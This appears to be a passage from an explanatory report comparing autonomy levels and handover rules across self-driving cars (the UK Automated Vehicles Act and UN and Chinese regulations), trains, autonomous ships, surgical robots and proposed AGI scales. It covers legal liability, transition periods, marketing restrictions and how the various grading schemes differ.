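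| Who decides whether the feature qualifies? | The manufacturer | The Secretary of State |
| Must the user react to an obvious failure without a request? | Yes | No |
| Must the car deal safely with an unanswered request? | Not necessarily | Yes |

The consultation had offered three standards for how safe such a car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three too low. Others argued that cars only 5% to 10% safer than people would save lives at once and improve later. The Law Commissions regarded the choice as political and left it to ministers.

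### The company behind the car

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act* in May 2024. A vehicle satisfies the Act's "self-driving test" if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when no one is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately if needed. SAE levels, by contrast, depend only on the design intent.

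The Secretary of State assesses the vehicle for use in particular places and circumstances, which are similar to an operational design domain. The vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and authorised cars must also make British roads safer overall.

Each authorisation lists the vehicle's self-driving features separately and specifies where each may operate, how the user switches it on and off, and whether it needs a person ready to take control. If there are several features, the specification must make it possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment. That should spare investigators some of the trouble they have with cars that combine features at several levels.

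Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the test, and it must be of good repute and financially sound. For journeys that need nobody in the driving seat, the Act provides for a licensed operator, which may be the same company, to detect and respond to problems.

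If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, the British Act treats this as a "traffic infraction", defined as anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if an individual had been in control. Nobody can prosecute the software, but the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Widen and Koopman's "Computer Driver" also compares the machine with an imaginary person, but their proposal concerns compensation rather than regulation.

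An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. Under it, the insurer pays injured people directly, and they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer and the manufacturer can dispute fault afterwards, so injured people do not have to wait for a verdict as the Benavides plaintiffs did.

### The user-in-charge

The person in the driving seat of an authorised car becomes a "user-in-charge" when the feature is engaged. That person must be in a position to take control but not be controlling the car. Under the second part of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, including dangerous driving, speeding and misuse of the indicators.

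For other purposes the user-in-charge is still the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user can still be prosecuted. The user must still arrange insurance and check the load, and can be liable for where they leave a parked car. A new offence covers using an automated car if it was obvious, when the feature was switched on, that the car's state would make that use dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

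The Law Commissions recommended that users-in-charge should be allowed to use a screen for entertainment only if it cuts out when the car issues a transition demand. Using a hand-held phone and sleeping would both stay forbidden. A user who slept would break a rule about their own conduct, but that would not make them responsible for how the car drove.

A transition demand starts a "transition period". The Act does not set its length in seconds, but the period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then do so. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout, give another alert when the period ends, and deal safely with a user who still has not taken over.

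The user's immunity continues after the car demands that they take over, but normally ends with the transition period. It lasts longer if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with an unanswered demand, as it is required to do. If a car simply switched itself off in traffic, the main legal problem would therefore fall to its maker rather than the user.

### The late takeover, replayed

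Suppose the commuter from the traffic jam is using an authorised feature in Britain after these provisions take effect, and the authorisation sets a ten-second transition period.

| Moment | The commuter's position in criminal law |
|---|---|
| The driver engages the system | Becomes the user-in-charge and is immune for the way the car drives |
| A tyre bursts, with no demand | Still immune, unless the tyre was obviously dangerous at the start |
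| The system issues its demand | Immune for another ten seconds |
| Ten seconds pass without a response | Loses the immunity, unless the car deals unsafely with the lack of response |
| The driver takes the wheel late | Is a driver again, without the immunity |
| The car stops in a live lane | Has no immunity if the car met its requirements, but the stop does not automatically count as the commuter's act |

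This settles several disputes that J3016 leaves open. Neither the request to take over alone nor the burst tyre returns responsibility to the commuter.

Suppose the commuter takes the wheel after eight seconds and hits a van half a second later, because the car had already moved into its path. The commuter is no longer the user-in-charge, but the Act's immunity still covers the results of what the car did earlier. The commuter loses that protection only if their own driving after taking control fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances and also contributed to the collision. This rule protects the driver Widen and Koopman worried about, who inherits a situation from which nobody could recover.

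If the commuter takes the wheel after twelve seconds, the extension no longer helps. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence, which for careless driving means showing that the commuter drove badly. Speeding requires no proof of carelessness, so losing the immunity could decide the case.

The stop in the live lane is less clear. The commuter never took control, and under the Act the car's behaviour is not to be treated as the user's doing "when it is not in fact so brought about". The defence would argue that the car initiated the stop, and the prosecution would answer that it stopped only because the commuter ignored it. A court would have to decide, but the driver of the van that hit the car could claim from the insurer in the meantime.

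The burden of proof also favours the prosecution at first. People who rely on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. If they argue that the car responded unsafely to an unanswered demand, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the evidence is likely to be in the car's data. The Act allows ministers to require companies to share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but does not mention the accused user. This gap seems worth closing in the detailed regulations, given that Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that crash data did not exist.

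### Two marketing offences

The Act creates two offences for businesses that promote vehicles to the public. The first is using certain words, reserved for authorised vehicles, to promote an unauthorised one. The second is communicating in a way likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Both carry up to two years in prison. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect.

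According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government has chosen eight terms to reserve from 7 January 2027: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Companies may still describe a single feature as "autonomous emergency braking", as long as this does not suggest that the whole car is self-driving.

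Tesla could not use the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for an unauthorised car in Britain, even though the name includes "Supervised". Level numbers are not on the list of protected terms. An advertisement for "Level 2++" would break the law only if it was likely to confuse drivers, and the same is true of "robotaxi" and "AI driver", which the government also left off the list, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026).

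For the confusion offence, the Act assumes that an unauthorised vehicle cannot travel autonomously, safely and legally, so a company cannot defend itself by proving that its car drives well alone. The prosecutor also does not have to find a buyer who was misled, which is the evidence Tesla says was missing in California. The company can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion.

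These rules change the incentive to declare a system Level 2. A carmaker can still avoid the duties of an authorised company by selling its system as driver assistance, but it then has to advertise the system that way.

The confusion offence concerns only what people believe the car can do. An advertisement showing drivers singing and clapping might encourage inattention without persuading anyone that the car was self-driving, and Koopman's objection to it would still apply.

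### What is in force in Britain

Most of this scheme is not yet law in practice.

| Provision | Position |
|---|---|
| Authorisation, the company's duties and the user's immunity | Not in force |
| Offences of tampering with vehicle software or installing unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Eight reserved marketing terms | From 7 January 2027 |
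| Confusion offence | Due on 7 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis |

No vehicle can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft from June to September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government intends to implement the Act in 2027.

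Until then there are no users-in-charge, so a British commuter cannot rely on the immunity. The government has started with passenger services, and in May 2026 it opened applications for a pilot scheme of taxi-like and bus-like services. Their customers are passengers, so the hardest part of the Act, the handover to a car owner who has been watching a film, will first be tested later.

### The UN rules of June 2026

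On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. The new regulation, number 185, applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules.

The forum worked on a parallel text called a Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own cars. GlobalAutoRegs summarises what that text demands of a manufacturer:

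- a safety management system;
- virtual, track and road tests;
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

NHTSA asked the American public for comments on the draft.

The UN regulation's central standard is close to the British one. The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A manufacturer has to meet that standard whatever SAE level it would assign to the system.

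The UN rules account for the person in the car by distinguishing features with a "fallback user" from features without one. The difference matters when a police officer signals to an automated car to pull over. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises an explanation of the rule that British delegates proposed in April 2026. The system must be able to detect and respond to such instructions. A feature with a fallback user, labelled ADSF-1, may do this by transferring control to that person. The manufacturer may also arrange for remote intervention or let the officer drive.

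Britain's Act covers an officer's instructions to a car in more detail. A car with a user-in-charge does not commit an infraction by failing to obey an instruction if it immediately issues a transition demand and passes the instruction on to the user before the transition period ends. The instruction binds the user once they take control or the period ends, whichever comes first, so a user who was watching a film may have to obey an officer they never saw.

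A fallback user is useful only if they are ready to take over. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs shows that one paragraph of the UN text refers to a person's gaze being directed to the area relevant to the driving task. Regulation 157 uses gaze in a similar way. Gaze has the same limit in both texts, because a person can look at the traffic without understanding it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates were still amending the fallback requirements in June, the month of the vote. The general standard seems to require an automatic stop like the one in Regulation 157, because a competent and careful driver would not let go of the wheel on a motorway just because a passenger had failed to take it. The standard therefore rules out the worse of Inagaki and Sheridan's two designs, in which the system simply switches off.

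Under the treaty procedure described in a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation takes effect on the date set in its text only for countries that have not given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it. It governs vehicle approval, so each country's own law must still determine whether the fallback user commits an offence by responding late.

### Driver assistance under UN and Chinese rules

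UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, refers to SAE Level 2 and leaves the driver responsible for driving. It goes further than J3016 by requiring the car to check that the driver remains engaged.

The forum extended these rules in 2026 with an amended version known as the 02 series. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, connects this version with Tesla's hopes of approval in the European Union and Britain. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected to the extension.

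Koopman's argument about Level 2+ and the IIHS survey of owners are both reasons to worry about any rule that lets the car do more while the driver's duty stays the same. But Regulation 171 requires a car to pass tests and monitor its driver, which makes it safer than a car that only needs the right label. As these systems spread, regulators should collect evidence about ordinary owners to determine whether the monitoring is good enough for city streets.

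China still uses level numbers in its rules. Its national classification, published in 2021, also runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance". The mandatory standard that takes effect in January 2027 therefore sets safety requirements for Level 2 systems. A carmaker can't meet them by declaring its design intent, and it gains nothing by calling its product "L2.9".

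China is moving closer to the UN approach on automated driving proper. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that China's corresponding rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

The Chinese example weakens the case against using level numbers in law. Koopman objects that companies can claim a low level to avoid regulation. That applies to California's permits, but the objection is much weaker where Level 2 cars must also meet demanding requirements. There is still a risk that a car near the boundary between levels may face different tests depending on how its maker describes it. Britain's authorisation scheme does not remove that risk, because a company can choose not to apply.

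### Has the handover problem gone?

The British rules solve part of the problem. They relieve the user of the duty to notice faults without a warning, which was the least reasonable requirement of Level 3. They also make someone responsible for what the car does if the user doesn't respond to a demand to take over.

Much of the rest is now decided before any crash. The company must justify the time it gives a person to take over driving, and the Secretary of State must accept it, rather than a court deciding afterwards whether ten seconds was enough. Both will depend on the same studies as everyone else, most of them done in simulators. The Law Commissions acknowledged that there was no clear evidence of how long people need, although reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate.

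The user still bears the risk that the period for taking back control is too short. If the authorisation requires ten seconds and the car allows ten, its demand complies with the rules. A user who needed fifteen loses the immunity, just like one who deliberately ignored the demand. The immunity ends at a fixed moment, though courts can make some allowance for the slower user when they apply the standard of careful driving, because it refers to "the circumstances".

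Drivers of Level 2 cars gain nothing. The Commissions wanted a clear line mainly because people who are passive may not monitor a machine reliably, yet this problem affects a person supervising driver assistance at least as much as a user-in-charge. A Level 2 driver whose mind wanders is still fully responsible, while a user-in-charge is excused, even if the two cars behave identically for an hour.

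The Commissions could reply that the law has to set a boundary somewhere, and that excusing Level 2 drivers would leave nobody watching the road. They would be right about criminal liability. Holding these drivers responsible makes the rules for driver assistance itself more important, including those on monitoring, limits on where the system works and honest advertising. Of these, Britain's Act covers only advertising, while the UN and Chinese rules address more of the design.

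It is still better to deal with the handover problem at the approval stage than in court. A commuter watching a film gets one attempt at responding to a transition demand, without practice, whereas a company and a regulator can test the demand on hundreds of people, including slow ones, and change the design before anyone is hurt.

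## Levels for trains, ships and surgical robots

Britain and the UN dealt with the handover between car and driver largely without SAE's numbers. Numbered levels may be poorly suited to safety rules in general, or driving may be an unusually hard case for them. Trains, ships and surgical robots help distinguish between these explanations. Railways still use grades of automation. Shipping regulators drew up four degrees of autonomy but then left them out of their code. Researchers grade surgical robots by autonomy, but the American regulator that clears the robots does not.

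### Grades of Automation on railways

International standards for urban railways define Grades of Automation (GoA) by listing the functions of running a train and who is responsible for each. The table condenses the version that Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
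|---|---|---|
| GoA0, on-sight | Controls the points | The driver does everything else, including keeping clear of other trains |
| GoA1, non-automated | Also secures the route, keeps trains apart and partly supervises speed | The driver drives, watches the track and controls the doors |
| GoA2, semi-automated | Also ensures a safe speed and drives between stations | The driver watches the track, controls the doors and handles emergencies |
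| GoA3, driverless | Also prevents collisions with obstacles and people | Staff handle emergencies and may control the doors |
| GoA4, unattended | Also controls the doors and puts trains into service | Nobody has to be on board, but control-centre staff may help in emergencies |

The regulator's table makes staff responsible for acceleration and braking at GoA2, although its key allows equipment to do the work. Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* assigns speed and braking at that grade to the system, and lists London's Victoria line as an example. The line has run automatically since 1968, with a driver in the cab.

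The Docklands Light Railway in east London has had no drivers since it opened in 1987. It corresponds to GoA3 because attendants on board close the doors, but the Office of Rail and Road notes that it could technically run at GoA4. Its grade reflects how the operator runs it, whereas SAE would grade it by what its designers intended. Metros are not consistent about this, and Community of Metros' *Research* found that some GoA4 lines use attendants anyway.

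That ambiguity causes few problems for a railway, because the operator knows who is on each train and what they have to do. For Tesla, a similar gap between design and use determined whether the company needed a permit.

### Closed tracks and a responsible operator

A metro operator controls the trains' surroundings as well as the trains, whereas a carmaker can limit its system to certain roads but can't fence them off. The British regulator expects an operator of unattended trains to keep unauthorised people off the track, as far as safety requires, and to stop running trains unattended if it knows someone is there. Before unattended running resumes after a break of more than 24 hours, a train without passengers must travel the whole line to check that it is clear.

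Closed tracks also make the handover to staff slower and safer. When an unattended train detects an obstacle, it brakes, and it should continue only after an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and confirmed that moving is safe. If the train breaks down, staff can drive it from a console on board, operate it remotely at limited speed or send another train to fetch it, while controllers hold other trains back. Stopping is still risky because passengers may get tired of waiting and climb out, so the operator needs an evacuation plan for every part of the line.

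GoA2 is the closest match to Level 2 driving, because the driver watches for people and obstacles while the machine drives. Bainbridge's point about monitoring should apply too. But the signalling keeps trains apart, and the driver is a trained employee who operates the doors every few minutes, which leaves less time for attention to drift.

A grade alone does not permit an operator to run trains. British law requires a full risk assessment for GoA2 or higher, and the regulator expects any system that replaces a person to be at least as safe as that person. An inspector can check much of a train's grade by seeing whether there is a driver in the cab, but could not check the design intent behind a car's level that way.

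Train passengers barely need to know the grade of automation, because they don't have to take over the driving. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* says their supposed reluctance to ride without a driver is more perceived than real.

### The four degrees of autonomy at sea

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began to review how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships. For that review, which it finished in 2021, it defined four degrees of autonomy:

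1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and support for decisions.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are on board and can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

These degrees depend both on whether software or a person makes the decisions and on where the people are. A ship that navigates by itself with a crew on board does not fit neatly into any of them. The IMO also accepted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

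According to *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022), IMO had asked a working group by 2022 to consider amending the degrees. IACS (2026), the association of societies that inspect and classify ships, dates the agreement on the terms "modes of operation" and "operational envelope" to June 2023. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, includes both terms but not the four degrees.

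### What replaced the degrees

The MASS Code keeps both of the underlying questions but applies them to individual functions. For each phase of a voyage, the ship's certificate comes with a record of who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. For an imaginary cargo ship without a crew, part of the record might look like this:

| Phase | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
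|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Software on the ship | Remote operator ashore |
| Open sea | Running the engines | Remote operator ashore | Master ashore |
| Port approach | Avoiding collisions | Remote operator ashore | Master ashore |

At sea, this ship would be at degree four for avoiding collisions and degree three for its engines. The Defense Science Board objected to levels for military vehicles in 2012 for much the same reason. The Code also defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or acting, the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded separately in 2000.

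IMO kept an operational design domain for each system and added an operational envelope for the whole ship. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. A ship may have several fallback states, and if none works, a contingency plan applies. J3016 has nothing as detailed, partly because it classifies features and is not used to approve vehicles.

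The Code is voluntary for now. In 2022 IMO planned to bring a mandatory version into force in 2028, but the date has since moved to 2032. Nobody has much experience with the new record, so it is too early to conclude that it works better than the degrees.

### The master's responsibility

A human master is always responsible for the ship's safe operation, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

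A new master at a remote centre should have enough time to get to know the ship and understand the situation before taking responsibility. This is a much better handover than drivers get in an automated car. In Britain, the transition period for taking back control ends whether or not the driver understands what is happening on the road.

Other provisions are less realistic. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, and an override should give them control immediately. The Code also calls for ample time to take over and for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive. But such duties are hard to design, especially for someone overseeing several ships. The Code addresses part of this problem, since adding a second ship to a remote centre may require a review of the original approval.

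Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, a specialist in the law of the sea, calls the main danger a "capability gap", in which a master may have the responsibility without the information, time or means to exercise it. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* gives the example of rescue at sea. International law obliges a master to help people in distress, so a master ashore needs an uncrewed ship that can take them aboard. A period of trials is due before the code becomes mandatory, and da Luz wants it to include failed overrides and poor connections as well as successful voyages.

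The Code does not determine civil or criminal liability. Naming a master makes clear who is in charge, but a court could still have to decide whether the master, the shipping company or the software's developer was at fault. A master who had no practical chance to intervene could still be blamed, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

### Six levels for surgical robots

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, from none to full. Guang-Zhong Yang, then director of a centre for robotic surgery at Imperial College London, wanted a classification to help overcome regulatory, ethical and legal barriers. The levels were meant to bring more scrutiny to robots with more autonomy, according to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017).

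Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and applied it to robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They screened 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023 and identified 49 robots. The definitions below are theirs.

| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon works without a robot | Not counted |
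| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot steadies or guides it | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon selects and sets up a task, and the robot carries out preprogrammed actions | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the patient, the surgeon chooses or revises one, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot selects and adjusts the plan, and the surgeon approves and supervises it | 0 |
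| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and performs the whole procedure without needing approval | 0 |

The Level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip surgery, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the levels do not fully measure risk, which depends on the procedure. Harvesting hair at Level 3 is presumably less dangerous than operating near a major artery at Level 1.

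A single researcher screened the records. The study excluded radiation systems because they make no incision, so its count leaves out some treatments performed mostly by machine.

The count is also getting old, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still uses its figures of 86% of robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3. The review gives suturing as an example of what the Level 3 robots can do, but none of the three robots counted at that level is a suturing robot.

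### Experts grade the same robot differently

On the 2017 scale, a device that its user controls entirely is Level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot, so they put remotely controlled instruments at Level 1. Many of their 42 Level 1 robots might therefore be Level 0 on the 2017 scale.

The disagreement over bone milling is more serious. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3 because it proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, describes the same kind of procedure as Level 4. It also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4. In that surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser follows a programmed sequence, which sounds more like Lee and colleagues' Level 2.

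One proposed definition of Level 4 for surgical robots lets the robot hand control to the surgeon when it is too uncertain to guarantee safety, yet requires it to be able to finish the operation without the surgeon's help. The definition does not explain how the robot could finish safely in such a case. Perhaps it could choose a safer but less effective procedure.

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, an international technical report on medical equipment instead describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. These closely resemble the functions in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scale. Lee and colleagues object that the report concentrates on technical measures and neglects how surgeons and robots work together.

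### How the FDA classifies the robots

The FDA regulates surgical robots by risk rather than autonomy level, and has put all 49 in Class II (moderate risk). It avoids the word "robot" for robotically assisted devices used in minimally invasive surgery. FDA (2015) reasoned that a robot must have some autonomy, whereas these devices perform tasks under the surgeon's control. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* likewise says such a device is "not actually a robot".

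That description suits remotely controlled instruments but not a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn that a series of small changes can add up to a very different machine. Recording the autonomy level at each clearance would make the accumulated change easier to see, even if the level did not determine whether a robot was cleared.

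The FDA submissions for two of the robots included machine-learning features. Companies marketed three others as having such features, although the FDA summaries did not mention them. Patients are more likely to see the term "artificial intelligence" in a brochure than "Level 3".

### When a level is enough

| | Trains | Ships | Surgical robots | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bounded is the task? | Closed track and fixed routes | Open water, within an approved envelope | One procedure on one patient | Public roads, often within a limited domain |
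| Who assigns the level? | The operator, with a legal duty to assess risks | Nobody; national authorities approve who does what | Researchers, usually after clearance | The manufacturer |
| Who takes over? | Trained staff | Qualified crew or remote operators | The supervising surgeon | The driver, often a private owner |
| How fast? | Often after the train has stopped | With "ample time", though an override must work at once | At once, if something goes wrong | Often within seconds |
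| Does the public see the label? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in advertising |

Shipping provides the best evidence against levels themselves. Professionals operate the ships, and nobody markets them to the general public, yet a single degree of autonomy still could not describe a ship on which control of each function can shift separately. Cars have the same problem, and better public education about the SAE levels would not solve it.

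Railways show that a single grade can be enough to describe automation when the surroundings are fixed and functions are automated in a fairly standard order. They are weaker evidence that grades make automation safer, because a metro's signalling, barriers and risk assessments would protect passengers however its automation was labelled. A driverless train on a main line with level crossings would need a description of those conditions as well as a grade.

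Experts' disagreements about a surgical robot's level do little harm while the level has no legal effect. But Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA might put Level 4 and 5 robots in Class III, which requires its slowest and most expensive form of approval. Experts disagree about whether bone milling belongs at Level 3 or Level 4, so a manufacturer would then have a strong reason to argue for Level 3, much as Tesla had a reason to declare Level 2.

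## Levels proposed for AGI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed levels for AI systems that write, program, search the web and operate other software. Nobody can list every task such a system might take on, whereas people who grade a surgical robot agree on its task because the procedure is known. Many of the proposals copy the form of SAE J3016, including its level numbers.

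Most of the new scales focus on one of the things people use a driving level to express, such as what a system can do or what its operator may delegate to it. This makes each scale clearer but also makes the scales easy to confuse with one another.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions of AGI and proposed a series of stages instead of a single threshold. They hoped the stages, like the levels of driving automation, would provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

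The scale grades systems separately on performance, meaning how well they do tasks compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks they can do. The paper divides generality into only two categories, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in 2023 and early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
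| 1, emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

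Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English. The ratings in the last column describe the chatbots of 2023 and are no guide to current models. A later revision of the paper kept the grades but renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" (Level 2) best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. But OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that act with great autonomy and do better than people at most work of economic value, a definition that Morris and colleagues place at Level 4. Two people could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

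The levels grade what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, even though it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers. They add that it might be only Competent in practice, since many users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

"Levels of AGI" does not include a test. It leaves open which tasks a general system must perform and what share of them, saying only that the share would be very high but probably not 100%. It does say that any test should cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Until somebody builds such a test, a rating on this scale is an expert's judgement.

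A fully self-driving car would be at Level 5 on SAE's driving scale, but Morris and colleagues would class it on their scale as a Level 4 or 5 *narrow* AI, because driving is one task however well the car does it.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told its staff about a scale of its own. The descriptions below combine Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* with Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

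1. Chatbots converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organizations do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI executives placed the company at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. The company called the scale a work in progress, and that placement is now as dated as DeepMind's ratings.

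Axios compared the stages to the driving levels, but they measure different things. The second stage concerns the quality of reasoning, the third how long a system can work alone, and the fifth the size of the job. They need not arrive in order, since a system could run errands for days without reasoning like someone with a doctorate. The stages are easier to defend as a company's forecast of what it would build next than as a measurement scale.

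### Scores and profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score AI systems as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI, and borrow their tests from psychology. The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of data on mental tests. The abilities include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score.

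GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives scores for only these two models, so GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still collect nine points for its speed. A system with nine perfect abilities and no capacity to retain anything new would score 90%, which sounds nearly complete, but Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. This is a good objection to the total score, although the ten separate scores would show the problem immediately.

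*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether answering prompts well is enough. A system could therefore reach 100% without ever carrying out a task by itself.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-wrote, proposes replacing the single grade with a profile of a system's results on ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas *Levels of AGI* used adults skilled at the task. The difference can be large. In chess, for example, a program that beats 90% of all adults may be weaker than most club players.

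Burnell and colleagues say that several of the faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests. They also recommend testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model then seems more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

An AI's test score can depend heavily on the software used to run it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The test requires an AI to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally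 thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test.

For a time, a great deal of money depended on the term AGI. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, traces the contracts between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but a panel of independent experts had to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Both companies had strong reasons to define the threshold, but they evidently found dates more useful. In April 2026 they replaced these triggers with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models.

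### Autonomy as a separate choice

None of these grades measures how much a system does without asking. *Levels of AGI* has a second scale for that, which runs from no AI at Level 0 through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as an agent at Level 5. Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's nor Google's five levels mentioned AI acting on its own initiative, which is true of DeepMind's performance grades but not of this second scale.

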